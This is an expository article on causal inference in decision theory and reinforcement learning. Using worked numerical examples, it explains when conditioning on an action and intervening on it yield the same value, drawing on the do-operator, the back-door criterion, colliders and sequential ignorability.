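# When conditioning on an action and intervening on it give a learning agent the same value

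## The two ways to value an action

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards), the value of an action is the reward an agent can expect from it. This is the sum of the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability if the agent takes the action. "If the agent takes the action" can be read in two ways. Conditioning uses the outcome's probability among the cases where the action occurs. Intervening uses the probability the outcome would have if something outside set the action, regardless of what would ordinarily have caused it.

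Conditioning on an action and intervening on it can give different probabilities, as an example in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) shows. The probability of illness given a visit to the doctor is high because visits are associated with illness, but avoiding doctors for that reason would not make anyone healthier. Sending someone to the doctor does not make that person ill, so the probability of illness after this intervention is the ordinary rate in the population.

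Let R be the reward, x the situation the agent observes, and a the action. The *observational action value*, E[R | x, a], is the expected reward when a is seen to occur in situation x. The *interventional action value*, E[R | x, do(a)], is the expected reward in situation x when an outside intervention sets the action to a, overriding its usual causes. The two values are often equal, but they can differ when a *hidden common cause*, also called an unobserved confounder, influences both the action and the reward and is missing from x.

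### Causal graphs, screening off and the do-operator

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it may directly influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, the technique goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and much of its present form comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. The *parents* of an action are the variables with arrows into it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) explains that an arrow only allows for a direct influence while a missing arrow rules one out, which makes the missing arrows the strong assumptions in the graph.

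The standard example in philosophy is a gene that inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, draws the example as a graph with one arrow from the gene to smoking, another from the gene to cancer, and none between smoking and cancer. The example assumes, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless. Smokers still get cancer more often than other people, because more of them have the gene.

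Once one knows whether a person has the gene, learning that the person smokes adds nothing:

P(cancer | gene, smoking) = P(cancer | gene, no smoking)

and likewise for people without the gene. The gene *screens off* smoking from cancer. The term belongs to an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* sets out: if two simultaneous events are positively correlated, some earlier common cause makes each of them more probable, and the correlation disappears when one holds that cause fixed.

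Pearl's do-operator gives intervention an exact meaning. To compute the effect of do(a), one deletes every arrow into the action, fixes the action at a, and leaves the rest of the graph alone. In algebra, the ordinary joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, which for the smoking example is

P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene).

Intervening with do(smoking) removes the middle factor. The gene keeps its ordinary frequency because making someone smoke doesn't change whether they have the gene.

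P(cancer | do(smoking)) is the probability of cancer under the distribution that belongs to the altered graph. It is written like a conditional probability, but Vassend (following the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock) notes that one cannot condition on do(smoking), because it is not an event in the original distribution. The claim that an ordinary conditional probability equals P(cancer | do(smoking)) is a substantive claim about the world and needs an argument.

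### The smoking gene in numbers

Suppose that half of people carry the gene, that 80% of carriers and 20% of others smoke, and that cancer strikes 50% of carriers and 10% of others whether they smoke or not. In a town of 1,000 people, the counts come out like this:

| | People | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers who smoke | 400 | 200 |
| Carriers who abstain | 100 | 50 |
| Non-carriers who smoke | 100 | 10 |
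| Non-carriers who abstain | 400 | 40 |

The 500 smokers have 210 cancers, a rate of 42%, and the 500 abstainers have 90, or 18%. If the whole town were made to smoke, the 500 carriers would still get 250 cancers and the 500 others would still get 50, for a total of 300, or 30%. If smoking were banned, the rate would also be 30%.

To turn these rates into values, let smoking be worth +1 to the agent and cancer −10.

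| | Cancer risk when one sees the act | Observational value | Cancer risk when one sets the act | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 42% | 1 − 4.2 = −3.2 | 30% | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Abstain | 18% | −1.8 | 30% | −3 |

Abstaining is better by 1.4 under conditioning, while smoking is better by 1 under intervention. The whole difference comes from the gene. Seeing someone smoke raises the probability that they carry it from 50% to 80%, whereas an intervention leaves that probability at 50%. The 42% in the table is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%.

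If the agent can observe the gene, the gene becomes part of x and the conflict disappears. For a carrier, smoking is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining is worth −5. For a non-carrier, smoking is worth 0 and abstaining is worth −1. Smoking is worth 1 more than abstaining in both groups. Conditioning and intervening give the same values here, which is an instance of a general result about agents who observe the parents of their action.

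The reversal can also occur without genes or a harmless act. Bareinboim and colleagues construct one in a clinic with two treatments, where age is the common cause of treatment and recovery. Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. Patients recover under A if their age is below 0.4 and under B if it is below a slightly lower cut-off, say 0.3. Treatment A is better, since it would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, while B would cure 30%. But in the clinic's records, A has a recovery rate of zero because only patients too old to recover received it, while B has a rate of 37.5%.

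### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have argued over these two calculations since the 1970s, under the names of evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Let o range over the possible outcomes and let U(o, a) be the utility, the philosopher's word for worth, of getting outcome o by way of action a. An agent who follows EDT picks the action with the highest

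V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o, a),

a formula that Armendt traces to Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965. An agent who follows CDT picks the action with the highest

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) U(o, a),

at least in the version built on Pearl's causal graphs. In the smoking example, V gives −3.2 and −1.8, so the EDT agent abstains. U gives −2 and −3, so the CDT agent smokes.

Some older versions of CDT do not use the do-operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents Brian Skyrms's version alongside several others. His version divides the world into possibilities according to the factors the agent cannot influence, calculates the act's value under each possibility, and weights those values by the factors' unconditional probabilities. With the gene as the factor, smoking has a value of 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −2 and abstaining has a value of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−1) = −3,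 which match the interventional values. All these versions are causal because the act never changes the weight on the gene.

The same encyclopedia entry calls an act *auspicious* if it is a sign of good things and *efficacious* if it is a means to them. Abstaining in the gene example is auspicious but not efficacious. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A closed box holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. The agent may take the closed box alone or also take a clear box holding a thousand dollars. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) uses a 90% chance of the million if the agent takes one box and a 10% chance if it takes both. Conditioning then values taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Intervening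 on the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so it values taking both at exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability that the million is there.

Cases like the smoking gene, where a harmless act is correlated with a disease because one condition causes both, are called *medical Newcomb problems*. They are more awkward for EDT than the original Newcomb problem. Many evidentialists accept taking one box in the original, but Vassend calls abstaining in the gene case irrational, and sophisticated evidentialists have mostly tried to avoid recommending it. They hold that the agent knows more than the statistics, perhaps through feeling a craving that already reveals the gene (the "tickle defence"), and that conditioning on this extra knowledge removes the correlation.

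### The same question for a learning agent

Philosophers usually assume that an agent already has its probabilities, but a learning agent has to estimate them from data, so the source of the data matters.

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps what an agent observes to an action. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the actions in the data. In the smoking town, it is to smoke 80% of the time with the gene and 20% without it. *Logged data* are records of situations, actions and rewards under a behaviour policy. An agent may learn *online*, from its own actions as it takes them, or *offline*, from a fixed set of records, typically of somebody else's actions. Bareinboim and colleagues call these two regimes "do" and "see" respectively.

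This distinction is different from the one between on-policy and off-policy learning. Learning is *on-policy* if the data come from the policy the agent is evaluating, and *off-policy* if they come from a different one. An agent that learns from its own stored experience from last week is off-policy but still online.

Whether conditioning and intervening give the same value depends more on what the agent choosing the actions could observe than on which agent it was. In an example that Schulte and Poupart borrow, a human driver brakes partly because of the tail light on the car in front, and a program learns from drone footage in which tail lights are invisible. The light influences both the braking and the chance of an accident, so for the program it is a hidden common cause. The program also could not carry out the driver's policy, because an *executable policy* uses only information that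 the learning agent also observes. Conversely, *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) treats another agent's records as interventional if that agent used no information beyond what the learner has. Practitioners often assume that there are no hidden common causes. For example, *WhatIf* (2026), which describes a predictive model for robots that handle objects, derives the equality of the two probabilities from the assumption that actions have no hidden confounding, together with a few standard conditions.

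In the smoking town, an agent that assigned people to smoke or abstain by coin toss would find cancer in about 30% of each group. An agent that read the town's medical records would find it in 42% of smokers and 18% of abstainers. Much of the disagreement between the philosophers is about whether an agent considering its own next cigarette should treat its choice like a coin toss or like another case in the records.

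### Three kinds of agreement

"The two methods agree" can mean several things, and apparent contradictions sometimes come from people using different meanings. The strictest is *equal values*: E[R | x, a] = E[R | x, do(a)] for every action a available to the agent in situation x. (The left side is defined only for actions that sometimes occur in x, since one cannot condition on an event with probability zero.) A looser meaning is *the same best action*, where the values may be wrong but the right action still has the highest one. A third is *the same average reward for a whole policy*: a learner that takes each action as often as the records show for each situation earns, on average, the recorded reward.

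Equal values guarantee the other two. Neither of the others guarantees equal values, or each other, as a few small cases show.

In the smoking town, half the people smoke, so the average recorded reward is 0.5 × (−3.2) + 0.5 × (−1.8) = −2.5. An agent that copies this by tossing a coin averages 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−3) = −2.5. The averages match because smoking adds the same +1 for everyone, so the total doesn't depend on who smokes. Checking the average reward would therefore never reveal that both conditional values are wrong and rank the two actions in the wrong order.

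In Schulte and Poupart's hockey example, conditioning on a shot gives a higher value than intervening to make the player shoot. The player and the opposing goalie are each healthy half the time. Close to the goal, the player shoots only when healthy, and scores only if healthy and facing an unhealthy goalie. A coach who cannot see the player's health finds that half of the shots from close range go in. If the coach orders a shot regardless of health, the chance of scoring is 1/4, because the player is injured half the time. Not shooting never scores, so shooting is the best action by either value. However, the player scores on 1/4 of the occasions close to goal, while a substitute with the same health odds who shoots at random half the time scores on 1/8.

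| | Equal values | Same best action | Same average when copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, gene hidden | no | no | yes (−2.5) |
| Smoking, gene observed | yes | yes | yes (−2.5) |
| Hockey, health hidden | no (1/2 and 1/4) | yes | no (1/4 and 1/8) |
| Clinic, age hidden | no | no | no (30% and 32%) |

In the clinic, the copy does slightly better than the physicians because they reserve the good treatment for patients it cannot help, and random allocation wastes less of it. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude more generally that copying how often an expert acts, without seeing what the expert sees, need not reproduce the expert's results.

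For many purposes, errors in the estimated values of actions matter little as long as the best action is still identified. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) considers a firm that sends an offer to customers if it raises their chance of buying by at least 1%. If the firm estimates a 9% increase for a customer whose true increase is 3%, the estimate is badly off, but sending the offer is still the right decision. The paper also argues that records with hidden confounding can lead to *better* decisions than a clean experiment, since records are plentiful and experiments are small. A biased estimate that varies little may fall on the correct side of the threshold more reliably than an unbiased one that varies a lot.

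That argument holds only if the bias is small enough or points in a helpful direction, and confounded records alone do not show whether it does. The rates in the smoking town would still be 42% and 18% if there were no gene and smoking caused the extra cancers, in which case abstaining would be right. More records of the same kind would not help. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) starts from the fact that, with hidden common causes, even infinite data may leave an action's effect somewhere between an upper and a lower bound. Its method separates the uncertainty that more samples would remove from the uncertainty they would not, and in tests on synthetic and real data it could detect when more samples would not help to find the best action. The remaining options at that point are to run an experiment or measure the hidden cause.

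## What an agent must observe for one decision

Conditioning on an action gives an agent the right answer if the agent observes everything that directly influenced the action, even if it does not observe everything that influences the reward. Schulte and Poupart prove this in two lemmas.

For the first lemma, take an action A, any outcomes Y, and a set of other variables X that includes all of A's parents. Then

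P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, do(a)).

Schulte and Poupart call a set of observable variables *action sufficient* if it includes every parent of the action. Their second lemma shows that, given the values of such a set, each outcome has the same probability whether the agent observes the action or an outside intervention sets it. An expected reward is a sum over outcomes, so the observational and interventional action values are equal too.

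### Why the values agree

Since an intervention removes the action's factor from the joint probability, it divides that probability by P(a | parents of a). If w stands for the values of all variables other than x, y and a, then

P(w, y, x | do(a)) = P(w, y, x, a) / P(a | parents of a).

The ordinary conditional probability is a ratio of two sums, where y′ runs over all the possible outcomes:

P(y | x, a) = Σ_w P(w, y, x, a) / Σ_w,y′ P(w, y′, x, a).

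By the first equation, each term in both sums equals the matching interventional probability multiplied by P(a | parents of a). If x includes all the parents, this factor is the same in every term and cancels, leaving P(y | x, do(a)). The factor changes from term to term if some of the parents are among the w.

The smoking town illustrates both cases. The table gives shares of the whole town, first as they are and then divided by each group's chance of smoking. The divided figures are the shares if everyone had to smoke.

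| | Smoke | Smoke and get cancer | Chance of smoking | Smoke, after division | Smoke and get cancer, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Non-carriers | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.21 | | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Among carriers, the cancer rate is 50% both before the division (0.20/0.40) and after it (0.25/0.50). Among non-carriers, it is 10% both times. The overall rate falls from 42% to 30% because the division multiplies the non-carriers' shares by 5 and the carriers' shares by only 1.25.

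In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, a talk on the same work, Schulte and Poupart give the intuition that if you see both the action and its parents, it doesn't matter whether the arrows between them are still there. The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Pearl (1995) drew the same conclusion in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* from the formula that removes the action's factor, and noted that James Robins had an equivalent formula in 1986. Most of Pearl's paper is about the harder case where some of the parents are hidden.

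The agent doesn't need to know the causal graph or which of its observations are the parents, as long as it observes all the parents. It also doesn't need to observe the other causes of the reward. Without them, its values are coarser because they average over differences it cannot see, but they are still correct. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), the published version of the work, restates the condition as whether the learner could execute the behaviour policy, which is more useful for sequences of decisions.

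### Actions that nobody chose

The cancellation in the proof works only if P(a | parents of a) is above zero. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) points out that derivations in causal inference often go from P₁ × Q = P₂ × Q to P₁ = P₂, which is valid only when Q is positive. For an agent, this requirement, called *positivity*, means that every action to be valued had a chance above zero of being chosen in the situation at hand.

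A deterministic behaviour policy violates positivity for every action except the one it picks. Suppose that all carriers in the smoking town smoked and nobody else did. An agent that observes the gene then observes every parent of the action, but its records contain no carriers who abstain. The interventional value of abstaining for a carrier is still −5, because the intervention does not change the link from the gene to cancer. The observational value is zero divided by zero. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) explains that probability theory does not fix a conditional expectation on events of probability zero. Values of −5 and +100 would therefore be equally compatible with the records. A learning program may still produce a number by extrapolating from other cases, but the lemmas do not justify trusting it.

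*On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) describes the same limit for reinforcement learning. A program learns the effects of actions by trying them, but it needs a causal model to predict the effects of actions it hasn't tried. In Pearl's example, a program has only ever set a variable Z and must now predict the effect on Y of setting another variable, X. In one causal graph, the answer is the probability of y among the trials in which Z was set and X happened to take the value x. In a slightly different graph, no algorithm can get the answer from those trials. Without a model, the program could not tell which of the two graphs applied.

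Causal inference often uses a much stronger version of positivity than the lemmas need. According to *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024), the most common version in the literature requires every combination of the observed variables' values to have a probability above zero. For a single decision, the agent only needs the situation x to occur and the action a to have some chance of being chosen in it.

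Continuous variables complicate this because any exact value, such as an exact dose of a drug, has probability zero, so the conditions are about densities instead. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) has an example where the density is zero over much of the range and conditioning and intervening still agree "almost surely", meaning everywhere except on a set of values with total probability zero. According to the notes, such agreement need not hold at every value. An agent about to set one exact dose would need a further condition to be sure of that dose's value.

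### The size of the gap

When the agent does not observe all the parents, the difference between the two values has a simple formula. Let u be a hidden factor such that x and u together include all the parents of the action. Assume that the action influences neither of them, as is the case when both are settled before the agent acts, and that each action has some chance of being chosen for every u that can occur with x. The observational value is an average over u:

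E[R | x, a] = Σ_u E[R | x, a, u] P(u | x, a).

The interventional value is also an average over u. Its expected rewards are E[R | x, do(a), u], which equal E[R | x, a, u] by the first lemma, since x and u include the parents. Its weights are P(u | x, do(a)), which equal P(u | x), because setting the action cannot change something the action doesn't influence. Hence

E[R | x, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | x, a, u] P(u | x).

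Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap:

E[R | x, a] − E[R | x, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | x, a, u] (P(u | x, a) − P(u | x)).

In the smoking town, smoking is worth −4 to a carrier and 0 to a non-carrier. Seeing someone smoke raises the probability that they carry the gene from 0.5 to 0.8. The gap for smoking is therefore −4 × 0.3 + 0 × (−0.3) = −1.2, which is the conditional value of −3.2 minus the interventional value of −2. Abstaining is worth −5 to a carrier and −1 to a non-carrier, and seeing someone abstain lowers the probability of the gene to 0.2, so the gap is −5 × (−0.3) + (−1) × 0.3 = +1.2. Conditioning undervalues smoking and overvalues abstaining by 1.2 each.

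The gap is zero if u makes no difference to the expected reward once x and a are known. E[R | x, a, u] is then the same for every u, and the differences in brackets add up to zero. The gap is also zero if the action carries no information about u once x is known, because every bracket is then zero. For example, if a coin toss decides who smokes, carriers are as common among smokers as among abstainers.

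The first of these conditions makes random exploration harmless. Many learning programs sometimes pick an action using a random number generator, which starts from a number called a seed. The seed is then a cause of the action that the agent usually doesn't observe. This would be a problem if the agent had to observe every cause, particularly in *structural causal models*, where each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and any randomness in a policy has to come from a hidden parent. Schulte and Poupart therefore relax the condition for these models, allowing the action to have a hidden parent, called a *noise variable*, as long as that parent doesn't directly influence anything else. The seed would stop being harmless if a simulator also used it to generate the rewards, because it would then be a common cause of the action and the rewards.

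If u has only two values, such as having the gene or not, the gap is the difference u makes to the expected reward multiplied by the change in the probability of u on seeing the action. For the cancer risk of smokers, this is (50% − 10%) × 0.3 = 12 percentage points. So the gap is zero only if u makes no difference to the expected reward or seeing the action doesn't change the probability of u.

When the confounder has three or more values, the terms can cancel by accident. Suppose a third of patients are young, a third middle-aged and a third old, and a treatment cures all the middle-aged and nobody else. Physicians give it to 20% of the young, 50% of the middle-aged and 80% of the old. Age influences both treatment and recovery, and the treated patients are older than average. But a third of them are middle-aged, the same share as among all patients, so the cure rate is one third whether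 we condition on treatment or intervene to treat everyone. If physicians treated 60% of the middle-aged instead, 37.5% of the treated patients would recover, while treating everyone would still cure one third.

Bayes' rule puts the formula in a form that covers all these cases. Given x, the gap is the covariance, across values of u, between the action's expected reward and the behaviour policy's probability of choosing it, divided by the overall probability of choosing it. Conditioning therefore overrates an action that the policy tends to choose where its expected reward is highest, and underrates one it tends to choose where the expected reward is lowest. In the three-age-group example, the covariance happens to be zero.

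### The hockey player and the coach

Schulte and Poupart's hockey example applies the lemmas to a single shot. Let the player's health (PH), the goalie's health (GH), closeness to the goal (CG), shooting (SH) and scoring (SC) each be 0 or 1. The rules for shooting and scoring are then

SH = PH × CG

SC = PH × CG × SH × (1 − GH).

A formula earlier in the paper leaves the player's health out of the scoring rule, but the numbers the paper reports follow the equation given here.

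Suppose a player is close to the goal and knows that they are healthy. The parents of the shot are health and closeness, and the player observes both. If the player shoots, they score whenever the goalie is unhealthy, which has a probability of 1/2. The probability of scoring is the same if someone orders the player to shoot. The player doesn't know the goalie's health but doesn't need to, because the goalie's health doesn't influence the decision to shoot.

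For the coach, who cannot see the player's health, the chance was 1/2 after seeing the player shoot and 1/4 after ordering the shot. The gap formula gives the same difference. A shot is worth 1/2 from a healthy player and 0 from an injured one, and seeing the shot raises the probability of health from 1/2 to 1, so the gap is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The value of 0 for an injured player's shot comes from the scoring equation. Injured players never shoot in this example, so no record could include that value. The player couldn't learn it from their own past games either, even though they observe every parent of the shot.

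Schulte and Poupart also consider a version in which the player's health still determines whether they shoot but doesn't affect scoring, so that SC = CG × SH × (1 − GH). The coach still can't see the player's health, but conditioning on a shot and intervening on it now give the same value.

| | Chance of a goal when a shot is seen | Chance of a goal when a shot is ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Player close, known to be healthy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
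| Player close, health hidden | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Player close, health hidden but irrelevant to scoring | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In their talk, Schulte and Poupart illustrate the second row with two hockey teams. Edmonton's players shoot only when they are healthy, and they score on half of their close shots. A Vancouver coach sees this and tells the Vancouver players to shoot whenever they are close. They score on a quarter of their shots, and the coach concludes that they are worse than Edmonton's players, without taking health into account.

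A third question is whether a shot would have scored when a close player did not shoot. In the version where health matters, a close player holds back only when injured, so the shot would certainly have missed. For a close player of unknown health, the chance of a goal is therefore 1/2 if the coach sees a shot, 1/4 if the coach orders one, and 0 if the coach asks what a shot would have done after the player held back. By a further lemma in the paper, these three probabilities are equal if the agent observes every parent of the action except noise variables and conditions on no effects of the action.

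The restriction on effects matters because an outcome can reveal a hidden cause of the reward. Suppose a healthy player passes instead of shooting, and the team scores a moment later. The goal shows that the goalie was unhealthy, so an earlier shot would certainly have scored. Before the goal, the player's best estimate of that chance was 1/2. This difference comes from learning something after the decision, so it remains even when the player observes their own health.

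### Conditions on the causal graph

Observing all the parents is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Pearl's 1995 paper gives weaker conditions that one can check on the causal graph.

In these conditions, a *path* is any chain of arrows between two variables, whatever direction the arrows point in. A variable on a path is a *collider* if two of the path's arrows meet head to head there. A set of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains an observed variable that is not a collider, or a collider that is unobserved and influences no observed variable. Observing a variable can therefore block a correlation between two others if it is their common cause, or create one if it is their common effect.

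A set Z satisfies the *back-door criterion* for an action and an outcome if it contains no effects of the action and blocks every path between the two that has an arrow pointing into the action. Pearl calls these back-door paths. They carry correlation that does not come from the action's effects. The action's parents always satisfy the criterion. Every back-door path reaches the action through one of these parents. That parent is not a collider on the path, because its arrow points towards the action, so observing it blocks the path.

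Suppose the smoking gene causes cancer only through a protein in the blood. The only back-door path then runs from smoking back to the gene, then to the protein, then to cancer. An agent with a blood test but no genetic test doesn't know the gene, which is the parent of smoking. But the protein blocks the path, and once the agent knows the protein level, the gene has no further bearing on cancer. Conditioning on smoking and intervening on it therefore give the same value at each protein level.

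Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator, and its second rule covers exactly this exchange. For a single action, the rule is

P(y | do(a), x) = P(y | a, x)

if x blocks every path between the action and the outcome in the graph that remains after one deletes all the arrows leaving the action. Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effects, so any path that is still open is a back-door path. The rule also allows x to contain effects of the action, which the back-door criterion excludes. The equation is then still correct, but it is about the probability of y after the action has already produced x. For an agent that observes x before it acts, this difference does not arise.

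The rule's condition is also necessary for the equation to hold in every model with a given graph, according to a lemma in *Front-door Reducibility* (2025). If the graph fails the condition, the equation can still hold in some models. It did with the three age groups, but only because the physicians treated exactly half of the middle-aged. An agent that knows only the graph therefore cannot rely on the equation when the condition fails.

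If the two values differ, it may still be possible to calculate the interventional one from records. Pearl gives an example in which smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and a hidden genotype influences both smoking and cancer but not the tar directly. With s ranging over smoking and abstaining, and t over levels of tar,

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ_t P(t | smoking) Σ_s P(cancer | s, t) P(s).

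The first factor is the effect of smoking on tar, which no open back-door path distorts. The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer, where conditioning on whether the person smokes blocks the back-door path through the genotype. Neither step requires observing the genotype. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, reports that other researchers have since proved the do-calculus complete, meaning that if its rules cannot turn a causal effect into an expression without the do-operator, the graph and the records together do not determine that effect.

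All of these conditions depend on the graph being right. Pearl calls this the basic limitation of the method, since we usually cannot test a graph's assumptions using observational records. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two partially observed environments that generate the same records, but conditioning and intervening agree in one and differ significantly in the other.

### When observing more makes things worse

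An agent that observes more may be no closer to satisfying these conditions if one of the things it observes is a collider.

Let U1 and U2 be independent fair coins, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The action copies U1 90% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise. The reward is U2, so the action has no influence on it. X is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ.

If an agent observes neither the coins nor X, conditioning on a = 1 and intervening to set it both give an expected reward of 0.5, because the action carries information about U1 but none about U2.

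Now the agent observes X. In 1,000 rounds, the coins match (X = 0) about 500 times, with two heads in 250 rounds and two tails in 250. In 225 of the rounds with two heads and 25 of the rounds with two tails, the action is 1. Among these 250 rounds with X = 0 and a = 1, the reward is 1 in 225 of them, or 90%. If an outside intervention sets the action to 1, the action no longer gives any information about the coins, and the expected reward when they match is 0.5.

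| What the agent observes | Value when a = 1 is seen | Value when a = 1 is set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X = 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| X = 0 and U1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 and U1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The path from the action to the reward is action ← U1 → X ← U2 → reward. X is a collider, so it blocks the path as long as the agent doesn't observe X. Once the agent knows that the coins match, evidence about one coin is evidence about the other, so the action becomes evidence about the reward.

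The mistake can lower the agent's reward. Suppose taking action 1 subtracts 0.2 from the reward and taking action 0 subtracts nothing. When the coins match, conditioning gives action 1 a value of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and action 0 a value of 0.1, so the agent takes action 1. It then averages 0.3, when action 0 would have averaged 0.5. An agent that never looked at X would have chosen action 0.

Observing X alone creates a gap of 0.4 between the value from conditioning on the action and the value from intervening on it. This happens even though X depends only on the two coins, which both land before the action, so the common safeguard of conditioning only on things the action cannot have influenced does not prevent it. If the agent also observes U1, which is the action's only parent apart from the noise that makes it deviate 10% of the time, the two values agree, as the last two rows of the table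 show.

The same thing can happen to a statistician who adjusts for too many variables at once. Pearl describes a study of how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The analysis has to remove confounding from two relationships, and adjusting for a different measured variable works for each. Adjusting for both variables together opens a path through two colliders, which confounds the relationship between the treatment and the intermediate variable again. Making the two adjustments separately avoids this problem.

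## What an agent must observe over a sequence of decisions

In a sequence of decisions, an earlier action can cause something that influences a later action. An agent may therefore value each action correctly at the time of that decision and still misjudge a plan made of several actions.

Suppose doctors give every patient a drug, after which half of them develop a symptom. The doctors then give a further treatment to 90% of the patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. With the symptom, 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients recover. Without it, 90% recover either way. For 1,000 patients, the records look like this:

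| | Patients | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom, treated | 450 | 225 | 50% |
| Symptom, untreated | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| No symptom, treated | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| No symptom, untreated | 450 | 405 | 90% |

The doctors' choice depends only on the symptom and chance. Once the symptom is known, conditioning on treatment therefore gives the same recovery rate as intervening to treat, and every row of the table gives the correct value of an action.

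Suppose someone has to choose a whole plan before the symptom can appear. Of the 500 patients who got the drug and then the treatment, 270 recovered, or 54%. Of the 500 who got the drug and no treatment, 420 recovered, or 84%. But if the doctors treated everyone, 70% would recover (half the patients at 50% and half at 90%), and if they treated nobody, 60% would. Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 10 points, but conditioning on the plan makes treatment seem to lower it by 30 points.

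This is because treatment is evidence of the symptom, which 90% of treated patients have, compared with 50% of all patients. Every patient's record shows whether they have the symptom, but the planner does not condition on it, so the symptom acts as a hidden common cause of treatment and recovery.

### Sequential ignorability

To get the values of plans from records, we need a condition on every step. Let x₁ be what the agent observes before the first action a₁, let x₂ be what it observes between a₁ and the second action a₂, and so on. The history at each step is everything observed and done up to that point. *Sequential ignorability* holds if, at each step, given the recorded history, the choice of action is independent of the outcomes each action would produce. For two steps, with X₂(a₁) as the observation that would follow a₁ and R(a₁, a₂) as the reward that both actions would produce,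 this means that

- given x₁, the choice of a₁ is independent of X₂(a₁) and R(a₁, a₂);
- given x₁, a₁ and x₂, the choice of a₂ is independent of R(a₁, a₂).

The doctors' records satisfy this condition. They would not if the doctors also treated patients who looked frail, frailty affected recovery, and nobody wrote it down.

The condition comes from James Robins's 1986 work. Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, report that Robins called it sequential randomization and later "no unmeasured confounding". They prefer a requirement called *stability*, which is defined without reference to the outcomes of treatments a patient never received. Stability holds if each new observation, given the history so far, has the same probability under the strategy we want to evaluate as under the doctors who produced the data. They argue that, on a close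 reading of Robins, the method needs only this equality.

Bareinboim and colleagues state the current version in terms of what causes each action. Every variable in the model that influences an action must belong to the history before it, and any remaining noise in the action must be independent of the noise in everything else. They prove that these conditions imply sequential ignorability, the assumption most of the literature starts from. They call that assumption opaque and untestable in practice, and hard to establish unless someone randomized the actions. A trial can do this by randomizing each patient again at every decision.

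Whether the condition holds also depends on which observations the new policy may use. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, two treatments each depend on the patient's current state, and the condition holds for policies that take the states as inputs. If the new policies must ignore the states, the condition fails even though the patients and doctors are the same, because the history no longer contains the causes of the treatments.

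The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The back-door criterion relaxes the requirement to observe every parent of a single action, and a *sequential back-door condition* does the same for several actions. Bareinboim and colleagues give a case in which a hidden factor influences both the second action and the state just before it. The stricter condition fails, but that state does not influence the reward, so the records still give the right value for every policy based on the first state.

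### The g-formula

Under sequential ignorability, we can compute the value of a plan from records, one step at a time. For two actions:

E[R(a₁, a₂)] = Σ_x₁ P(x₁) E[R(a₁, a₂) | x₁]

= Σ_x₁ P(x₁) E[R(a₁, a₂) | x₁, a₁]

= Σ_x₁ P(x₁) Σ_x₂ P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) E[R(a₁, a₂) | x₁, a₁, x₂]

= Σ_x₁ P(x₁) Σ_x₂ P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) E[R(a₁, a₂) | x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂]

= Σ_x₁ P(x₁) Σ_x₂ P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) E[R | x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂].

The second line adds a₁ to the condition, which ignorability at the first step allows. The third line averages over the next observation. The fourth adds a₂, using ignorability at the second step. The last line replaces the hypothetical reward with the recorded one, because the two are equal for a patient who received both actions. The result is Robins's *g-formula*, and every term in it is an ordinary conditional probability or average.

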